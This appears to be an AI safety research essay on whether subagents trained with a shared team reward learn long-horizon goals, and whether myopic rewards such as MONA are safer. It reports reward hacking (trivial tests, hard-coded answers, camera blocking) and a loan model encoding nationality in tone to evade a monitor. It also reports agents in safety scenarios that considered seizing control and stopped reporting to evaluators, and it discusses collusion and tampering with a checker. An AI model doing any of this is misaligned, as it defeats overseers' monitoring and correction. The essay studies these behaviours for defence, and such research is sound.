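Under a shared reward, the policy gradient selects for a subagent's effects on the final result. This doesn't establish that the trained subagent represents that result and pursues it, including in situations that training didn't cover. Even a complete record of the training rewards wouldn't settle what goals, if any, the model learned. Only experiments can show whether it generalizes this way.

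*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent in a simple video game that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead. In training, reaching the end had also meant collecting the coin. Similarly, a subagent that reports correct birth years in training might be following a routine, writing whatever makes the orchestrator move on, or trying to answer the user's question correctly. All three would earn much the same reward except in unusual situations.

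### What training rewards and what the model learns

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith defines an *intuitive episode* as any natural-looking unit that a developer decides to call an episode, such as a game of chess. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. A subagent's run looks like an episode because it starts with an instruction and ends with a report, but under a shared reward the incentivized episode continues until the checker's verdict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, even if they come from many different transcripts, which leads to the same conclusion.

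A model can learn a goal whose time horizon is longer or shorter than the incentivized episode. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, but the model learns to maximize gold coins over all time. That goal could earn as much reward as one limited to the ten minutes. Similarly, a subagent rewarded only for its subtask could learn a long-term goal, while one trained on the shared final reward could learn only good search habits.

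In one test of which consequences a training method rewards, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If training counts only the current day, the agent should learn to take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple agents in 2020, and Carlsmith reports that basic policy-gradient methods learned to take it. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward that follows each action, sometimes learned to give, even though it also ignored rewards on later days. An agent that usually gave had usually received 10 points from the day before, so giving appeared to increase its reward. Two of the five agents in one comparison ended up giving almost 90% of the time.

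GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so this evidence suggests that a subtask reward will keep the subagent's incentive short-term. Selection outside the gradient can lengthen its horizon again. Krueger and colleagues found that training a population of agents and selecting among them also favoured giving. A developer does something similar when they train subagents on subtask rewards and keep the checkpoint that leads to the best final answers. Carlsmith thinks such selection may be much weaker than the gradient, which is plausible when a developer chooses once among ten checkpoints after hundreds of updates. Choosing the checkpoint by its subtask score would avoid this effect.

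### Habits, acceptance or team success

The simplest possibility is that a subagent learns habits that complete subtasks well, such as trying several search terms, opening the original source and stopping once it has the answer. A shared reward reinforces these habits because they help the team, but the subagent can follow them without any idea of the final answer. It is most likely to learn only such habits when tasks are alike, it sees only its instruction, and it can affect nothing except its report. For example, if every task compares two birth years, the same routine always works best, so training doesn't distinguish between a subagent that only follows the routine and one that pursues the routine's purpose.

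Experiments with single agents show that an agent can keep acting as if its training horizon still applied after training. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), an agent trained with a horizon of five steps often stopped too early in evaluation, although it could have continued for much longer.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes the opposite problem in command-line agents. On one task, a model trained with a horizon of 8K solved five of eight attempts and took 13.0 rounds per attempt, while a model trained with a horizon of 16K solved three of eight and took 23.1 rounds. With so few attempts, the difference in success could easily be chance, but failures on another task show that persistence can do harm. There, the 16K model often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue, and then repeated its corrections or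 broke the script. The same persistence helped on tasks where the agent had to recover from errors. So both studies found that agents carried over how long to keep going, which is different from carrying over a more distant goal.

A subagent may instead learn to write reports that the orchestrator will use without further checking. If the subagent can affect only its report, it influences the final score only through the orchestrator's reaction. The orchestrator is also present in every rollout, while the users' questions keep changing. Suppose the report the orchestrator is most likely to accept is wrong in only 2% of subtasks. A subagent that aims for acceptance then lowers the team's success rate by at most 2 percentage points, and training has few chances to correct it.

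*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that a policy pursuing a substitute goal can be close to optimal if situations that separate that goal from the true one are rare in training. The paper proposes training for the worst case, measured by how far the policy falls short of the best possible result. In its experiments, this made wrong goals less common but didn't eliminate them. To apply this to subagents, a developer could add subtasks in which a wrong report looks more convincing than the right one.

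A subagent is more likely to learn to aim for acceptance if the orchestrator can't verify reports and the orchestrator's preferences stay fixed for a long time. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a fixed preference, in which a reward model's score rose by half a standard deviation whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that didn't, but both eventually used the word in nearly every response. This experiment is most comparable to subagent training when the orchestrator grades the reports. Under a shared reward, only preferences that do little harm to the answer would last.

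The most important possibility for safety is that the subagent acts for the team's final success. It would then choose what to report, and what else to do, based on the expected effect on the final answer. Redwood Research suggests that training might produce such a goal because a goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more circumstances than a routine that applies in a few. A network that handles a hundred kinds of subtask could learn a routine for each, or learn to work out what would help answer the user's question.

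A reader commenting on *Physics of RL*, an essay that models how reward-seeking might emerge, adds that training on varied tasks favours a general pattern only if an update on one task strengthens the pattern on others. The reader also suggests that a model reasoning explicitly about reward may find effective strategies sooner, even if the reasoning doesn't help at first.

For a subagent to learn to act for the team, several things help:

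- The subagent sees the user's question, or enough of it to work out which reports would help.
- The tasks vary, so that the same finding calls for different reports. A doubt about a birth year, for example, matters only when the two people are close in age.
- The subagent can edit shared files or message teammates, which gives it ways to help other than writing a good report.
- The same weights also train as the orchestrator. They then have to represent the question and the final answer anyway, and a subagent could use those representations without learning them separately.

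A subagent that acts for the team might value either the score of the whole rollout or only the credit that its own words receive. Redwood Research notes that a single reward at the end makes these motives indistinguishable, because the credit for each action equals the final reward. The motives would lead to different behavior under M-GRPO, where part of the subagent's reward is a grade for its own work. A subagent that valued only its own credit would protect that grade at the team's expense whenever doing so earned it more credit. Redwood Research thinks this narrower motive might be safer, because collusion between separate actions may be harder, but it doesn't find this very reassuring.

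### Evidence from trained teams

No direct test of this on subagents has turned up in research from 2025 and 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Avalon-M1, whose CEO and specialists share weights and learn from one collective reward. Zarov and colleagues found that the share of team rollouts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% early in training to nearly 60%. The offers also became more specific. In a task about betting on American football, one specialist found no model in the shared workspace, asked the teammate building it how the work was going, and offered to help.

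Some of the organisation's working practices carried over to tasks outside training. On three held-out benchmarks, the share of opening plans that divided the programming by component fell from 62% to 17%, because teams increasingly had one agent write the code and others test and review it. But these benchmarks used the same CEO, message board and tools as training, so agents could apply their habits without pursuing the team's success as a goal.

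Zarov and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the model in games it had never trained on. In the stag hunt, eight players each choose between a safe reward of 4 tokens and a larger one that they receive only if at least six choose it. In the public goods game, players decide how much of their money to contribute to a common pot. An agent that had learned to pursue the success of any group it belonged to should have become more cooperative in both.

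| Game | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: players choosing the joint option | 98% | 56% |
| Public goods: average contribution | 49% at step 50, 81% at step 100 | 31% at step 150, 51% at step 200 |
| Public goods with punishment: average contribution | 94–97% throughout | 94–97% throughout |
| Two rival teams: tokens spent on harming the other team | 56% | 10–12% |

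The results don't show a general commitment to the group. In the stag hunt, the agents increasingly justified their choices by the safety of the guaranteed reward and the risk that others wouldn't join, though their language didn't become more self-interested as training went on. In the game with two teams, the agents harmed their rivals less but kept more tokens for themselves, and they never gave more than 1% to a pool that benefited everyone. Cooperation held up where other players could punish anyone who gave too little.

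This is weaker evidence against a learned team goal than it may seem. Each player in these games has a separate payoff, and no orchestrator combines the results into one answer. An agent that had learned to maximize its own organisation's score would have no particular reason to treat the other players as part of that organisation. There was also no matched single agent for comparison, so something other than the collective reward may have caused the changes.

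The model's refusals in the safety scenarios are evidence of how agents act outside their assignments. No agent took control from a human committee in 300 runs, although about nine in ten considered it. None joined a cyberattack that would have helped with an unsolvable task, even when other agents pressed them to. But the share of runs in which an agent told the evaluations team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by step 186, although agents in 70% of runs still considered doing so at step 200. If these agents had learned to pursue the team's score, that goal was not strong enough to make them take control or join the attack. The decline in reporting could come from a habit of dealing only with teammates or from a goal that gives no weight to anyone outside the team.

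Jha and colleagues tested whether the cooperation that teams of four learned in the number task carries over to teams of up to sixteen. With eight agents, teams trained on a shared reward succeeded more than twenty times as often as teams trained by imitation. They still did better with twelve agents, but all the methods did poorly with sixteen.

The agents can't have memorized a response to every possible set of messages. An agent in a team of four has three teammates, each of whom may or may not have reported, so there are 8 combinations, and in a team of sixteen there are 32,768. Jha and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn a rule, such as waiting until everyone has reported. But an agent can follow that rule without representing the team's success, and the test didn't change the task. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) warns that agents that develop their communication together for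 one environment may not work well with new partners or in a new environment.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

A developer can distinguish the three explanations by observing a subagent in an unusual situation where they predict different behaviour. In the Forbes example, the developer could run four tests on a trained subagent.

The first is an instruction that conflicts with the overall goal. The user asks about the 2025 list, but the orchestrator's instruction says 2024, and the subagent can see both. A subagent with good habits, or one that wants its report accepted, will probably answer for 2024. One that acts for the team will point out the mistake or look up 2025 as well. A careful assistant might do the same without any team training, so the developer should include cases where the same person leads both lists and the mistake makes no difference. A subagent that acts for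 the team would correct the mistake more often when it affects the final answer.

The other tests can also be run with the user's question hidden from the subagent. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) uses a suitable setup, in which a subordinate agent sees only the delegated instruction, not the original task or the delegating agent's reasoning. If a subagent behaves the same way whether or not it sees the question, it is probably following a habit.

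Another test lets the subagent help one of the orchestrator's other subagents, but only by doing worse on its own subtask. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a design that could be used for this. Each of two agents faces a choice with a hidden unsafe option that only the other agent can uncover. An agent can earn 0.35 points by answering its own question, or it can give up those points and lose a further 0.10 to uncover the danger and warn its partner. In one version, a successful team earns 1 point, and the experimenter sets how the agents divide it. If the helper receives 40%, it gains 0.40 and loses 0.45 by helping, while its partner gains 0.60. Varying the helper's share and the points lost by helping shows whether an agent responds to its own payoff or the team's.

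Malenfant tested finished models with a scripted partner. When helping left an agent 0.05 points worse off, GPT-5.6 Sol never helped, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped 14.8% of the time. Across all the decisions in which helping left the agent worse off, Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered every payoff question correctly. The study doesn't show what in their training caused the difference. One version of the test also isn't enough, because when Fable 5 played the whole game without a scripted partner, it uncovered the danger only 5.6% of the time if doing so meant losing 0.15 points.

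Team success can be misleading too. Malenfant automatically improved the prompt of another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Its teams' success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents uncovered dangers for each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. They had learned to predict the unsafe option from the visible values, because the highest-value option was always unsafe. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and after a further change it fell to zero. A test for subagents should therefore vary such clues, so that an agent can't succeed by recognizing a pattern from training.

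The best way to tell whether a subagent aims for the orchestrator's acceptance or the team's success is to test which errors it fixes in its own draft. The subagent discovers a flaw that takes a few more steps to correct. In some cases the flaw is a missing link, which the orchestrator will notice but which doesn't affect the answer. In others it is a wrong year, which does affect the answer but comes from a page the orchestrator can't open. A subagent that aims for acceptance will add the link and leave the year. One that acts for the team will correct the year, and may skip the link if the extra steps lower the shared reward.

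The last test gives the subagent a chance to affect the result outside its assignment. In a shared folder, the subagent finds the orchestrator's draft answer, which has a mistake in a part the subagent wasn't asked to check. In a riskier version, which needs an isolated computer, the folder also contains the checker's stored answer. A subagent that pursues a right answer would correct the draft, while one that pursues the score might change the stored answer. Redwood Research describes similar experiments, called honest tests, which truthfully offer a model control over its own training, but warns that the model may not believe the offer. Leaving the stored answer alone is therefore weaker evidence of what the subagent pursues than changing it.

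| Situation | Good habits | Aiming for acceptance | Acting for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the wrong list | Follows the instruction | Follows the instruction | Corrects it if the answer depends on it |
| Helping a sibling costs points | Helps only if training made it routine | Helps only if the orchestrator asks | Helps if the team gains more than the subagent loses |
| A visible flaw that doesn't affect the answer | Corrects it at its usual rate | Corrects it | Leaves it if correcting it has a cost |
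| A hidden error that changes the answer | Corrects it at its usual rate | Leaves it | Corrects it |
| A mistake in someone else's part | Ignores it | Ignores it | Corrects it or reports it |

A real subagent may show a mixture of these patterns. It may also behave helpfully because of its earlier training, so a developer has to compare copies that started from the same checkpoint. Eight versions would cover every combination of a shared or a subtask reward, one network for both roles or separate weights, and whether the subagent saw the user's question during training. With 400 test cases per version, the difference between two versions would again have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Extra test cases can't remove chance differences between training runs, so each version needs several runs. At about $50 per run, which is what the small reproduction of the number task cost,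 three runs of each version (24 in total) would cost $1,200, though training with web searches would cost far more.

The clearest evidence that a subagent had learned the orchestrator's horizon would come from subagents with separate weights and a shared reward. On unfamiliar tasks, they would correct hidden errors and act outside their assignment mainly when the final answer depended on it. Copies trained on subtask rewards would do neither. If the pattern appeared only when both roles used one network, the horizon would probably have come from training as the orchestrator. If corrections instead depended on what the orchestrator could notice, the subagents would have learned to try to get their work accepted. A positive result from small models could be convincing, but a negative one would be weaker evidence because small models may not be able to work out what the final answer depends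 on.

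## Deciding whether to restrict subagent rewards for safety

Even if developers can't tell which horizon a subagent will learn, they can decide which consequences to reward in training. One proposal is to reward each subagent only for its own subtask. A grader scores the work when the subagent returns its report, and later events don't change the score.

### The case for the restriction

Under this rule, a subagent earns no reward for its report's effect on the orchestrator's later decisions, as with the omitted doubt in the Forbes example, or for interfering with other instances. Suppose a subagent deletes a sibling's note from a shared folder because the note would have confused the orchestrator. A shared reward reinforces the deletion if it improves the final answers, but a subtask reward doesn't.

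Subtask scores also let people check the work in pieces, because a reviewer needs only the instruction, the report and the subagent's sources to verify each score. To see what a shared reward has reinforced, the reviewer has to work out how the reports combined to affect the result. If five subagents each have two ways of wording a report, there are 10 individual reports but 32 combinations.

The idea of optimizing an agent for only some of its effects predates teams of language models. *Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, 2019) lists three names for it: Evan Hubinger's "myopia", "stop-gradients", and Demski's own "directionality". A stop-gradient makes a training program treat a quantity as fixed when computing an update. In Demski's example from game theory, a player's strategy affects the player's payoff both through the player's own actions and through what the other players know about the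 strategy. At an equilibrium, each player has chosen the best actions but takes the others' strategies as given. A subagent with a subtask reward is a partial agent in a similar sense, because its report affects the final answer but training adjusts the report only for its effect on the subtask grade.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made a related case for AI services, which perform bounded tasks with bounded resources and time. Drexler argued that developers could get very general abilities by combining many services, without building a single agent that pursues open-ended goals. A subagent looks like such a service because it has one job and ends when it reports. But under a shared reward, only its lifetime is bounded, and it needs a bounded reward as well to have a short horizon.

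### MONA's method

The nearest experimental evidence comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step of an agent's work on the rewards from that step and all later ones. MONA trains step $i$ only on

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i) = r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

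where $s_i$ is the situation and $a_i$ the action. The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help. The overseer must make this prediction without seeing what the action led to.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the hack requires at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified causal model, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent does. A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval.

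In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah give two reasons they consider this progress. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation than a long plan does, and developers can choose steps small enough to limit the harm each can do.

### Three experiments

Each experiment compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks.

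In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program, and the program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For example, when asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests than with ordinary training, but higher on good tests that the experimenters had kept back. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

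The loan task looks much more like a subagent reporting to an orchestrator. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

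Ordinary training reached a nearly perfect score, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. When the experimenters changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more negatively. With MONA, the score stayed close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

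In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary training still produced the hidden signal. The penalty therefore can't explain the hiding, and a better-designed penalty might not have prevented it.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a 16-square grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect twice the reward. MONA agents pushed in one box. As the experimenters lengthened the horizon, agents increasingly learned to block the camera. When an agent that already blocked the camera every time was trained with MONA, it stopped doing so, which shows that MONA can also remove a hack the agent has already learned.

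### What MONA gave up

MONA agents earned less of the reward that developers could measure. In the loan task, they made the rewarded decision about 70% of the time instead of nearly always, and in Camera Dropbox they collected one box instead of two. These losses were desirable because the extra reward came from cheating. When the extra reward doesn't come from cheating, the same restriction could prevent an agent from learning a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant Go move that expert observers first thought was a mistake.

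The loss in performance depends on how well the overseer predicts. With perfect predictions, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the overseer predicts how well a human expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. With very noisy predictions, the Camera Dropbox agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, although some horizons still gave good results without reward hacking.

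*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with small models trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original experiment's released data. Heath's run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that has learned hardly anything has little chance to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. It does suggest that building a good overseer may be the hard part.

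### When the approval depends on the outcome

In another experiment important for subagents, Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval for the summary. The summary writer again learned to signal nationality, this time by exploiting how the frozen model reacted to tone.

A reward that arrives when the subagent ends can still train it to steer what the orchestrator does next, as with potential-based shaping. Credit methods such as C3 have this property by design. Freezing the orchestrator wouldn't help, because the subagent could then learn the orchestrator's reactions more easily.

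The experiments provide little evidence about separate agents that train together. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game for two agents and expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### How a subtask reward differs from MONA

A subtask reward resembles MONA if a subagent's whole run counts as a single step, but that step can contain dozens of searches and file edits. A subagent could weaken a test early and pass it later, which is a multi-step hack inside one subtask. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For subagents, that means assigning short subtasks or scoring parts of a long one separately.

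Unlike a plain subtask reward, MONA also rewards foresight. In the two-door problem, a grader with foresight would predict which door makes the whole trip shorter and reward the worker for taking it. For a research subagent, the grader could read the user's question and judge whether a careful reader would find the report useful, without seeing how the orchestrator used it. The subagent could then earn credit for reporting that two people share a name, even if it wasn't asked to.

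The biggest difference is that MONA shortens the horizon of every step, while the proposal for subagents still has the orchestrator learn from the final answer.

### Objections and replies

Even with restricted subagent rewards, the team may still pursue long-horizon plans if the orchestrator keeps its long horizon. In the loan task, the orchestrator could ask for summaries that stress the risks for English applicants and the strengths for Welsh ones, and each subagent would get full marks for following its instruction. The plan would now have to appear in the instructions, where a monitor can look for it, rather than in a private habit of each subagent. This helps only if someone compares the instructions, since each may look harmless alone. The developer could go further and use MONA on the orchestrator, with an overseer approving each plan before the subagents start, but the team would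 then give up plans that the overseer can't follow.

If the two roles share weights, the subagent can also learn the orchestrator's optimization horizon, as the update formula showed. The loan experiment is mildly reassuring because one model wrote the summaries and made the decisions, and its summaries stayed neutral under MONA even though the model learned from the loan results when making decisions. But making a one-word decision gives a model little practice in writing persuasive summaries. An orchestrator writes instructions and answers, which are more like reports, so a separate adapter for each role is still safer.

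Another objection is that an orchestrator that grades its own subagents may have learned from training on final rewards which reports lead to high scores, so making it grade before it answers isn't enough. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with a prediction market as overseer. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, predict a high reward and bid up the approval without mentioning the trick. An orchestrator could likewise give high grades to reports that suit its own aims. A judge that has never trained on the final reward avoids this problem, though it may be worse at predicting what the orchestrator needs.

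Subagents can game subtask scores too. MONA has the same weakness, and in the programming task the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. Supporters reply that a hack confined to one subtask is easier to find and does less damage than one spread over a whole rollout. This is plausible for a short web search, but much less convincing for a subagent that works for hours with access to other computers, because it could do serious harm within a single subtask.

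Restricting subagent rewards also reduces useful cooperation, and the loss was severe when Jha and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own lists. A grader can recover some of that cooperation by rewarding subagents for providing information that others are likely to need. But it can reward only the help it recognizes, while a shared reward can also teach forms of help that nobody predicted. The developer can't keep all of those while excluding every unforeseen way of influencing the team, because training discovers both in the same way.

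Finally, myopic training may not produce myopic reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay by Xu and Hubinger, illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 from the next episode's agent. An agent that cares only about its own episode should press it. But if all the agents reason alike, each might conclude that its predecessor will make the same choice it does. Each gets 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press and 0 if none does. So an agent that cares only about its own episode can still choose not to press, as if it cared about later ones.

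This matters for subagents because copies of one model probably reason alike. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training works against such deals, as it did among the four copies in the number task. But those models were very small, and a more capable model might work out the argument for itself. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah raise a similar concern, which they attribute largely to the researcher Richard Ngo. They worry that an agent might reason about its own goals and take a single step that commits its later selves to them. A subtask reward removes one incentive for this but can't rule it out.

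### Four arrangements compared

The table compares the choices open to a developer whose orchestrator learns from the final answer.

| Arrangement | What it limits | What it doesn't limit | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | Subagent behaviour that lowers the final score | Influence on later steps and other instances | A noisy signal in large teams, but no subtask graders |
| Subtask reward, shared weights | The subagents' direct incentive to influence later events | Habits or goals that spread from the orchestrator's training; gaming of the grader | A grader for each subtask and some lost cooperation |
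| Subtask reward, separate weights | The direct incentive and the spread from the orchestrator's updates | The orchestrator's instructions; gaming of the grader; goals from earlier training | The same, plus an extra adapter or network and less data for each role |
| Frozen subagents | Any new incentive from this training | The orchestrator's instructions; habits already in the checkpoint | No improvement in the subagents' skills |

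A mixture of rewards, as in M-GRPO, falls between the first three rows. Giving the final answer a smaller share of the subagent's reward weakens the incentive to steer the orchestrator but doesn't remove it. When two reports get the same subtask grade, even a small share can determine which one training reinforces. If the purpose of the restriction is safety, foresighted approval is a better way to recover cooperation.

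### When the restriction is worth its cost

The case against restricting rewards is strong when developers can detect the problem the restriction is meant to prevent. If subagents start to mislead the orchestrator, the developer can improve the monitoring or shorten the horizon then, without having accepted weaker teams in the meantime. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too limited in use to justify it.

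That advice assumes low stakes, which is harder to defend now that hundreds of agents have attacked a real company together. Nobody has shown that a shared reward caused the attack. Waiting for visible problems also fails if subagents learn during training to hide them. In the loan task, the model got an excellent score and the monitor flagged nothing, even though the model did exactly what the experimenters had tried to prevent.

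A developer can weigh the failures the restriction causes against the concealment it prevents. Suppose that, in 1,000 tasks, the restriction causes 40 extra failures but prevents 15 cases in which a subagent conceals something important. The restriction is worthwhile if a concealed problem does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an ordinary failure. A concealed problem probably isn't that harmful in trivia questions, but it easily could be in medical or security work. To estimate the number of concealed problems, the developer can plant known reasons for doubt in the subagents' sources and count how often the reports omit them.

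The restriction makes most sense when the final checker is easy to fool, the subagents can affect more than their own reports, and an independent grader can judge each subtask. It may then reduce performance only slightly, or even improve it, as it did in the crafting game. If the subagents already have the skills they need, it is simpler to freeze a checkpoint that never learned from final results. Otherwise, separate adapters and a judge that never sees the final score are worth the modest extra expense.

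The case for restricting subagent rewards is weak when a reliable program checks the final answer, the subagents work in a sealed environment, and success depends on sharing unexpected findings. For example, when a team of agents searches for a formal proof, persuasion can't get an invalid proof past the checker. An agent that steers its teammates towards a valid proof is therefore mostly doing what the developer wants. A shared reward is reasonable there, as long as the agents can't reach the checker or anything outside the environment.
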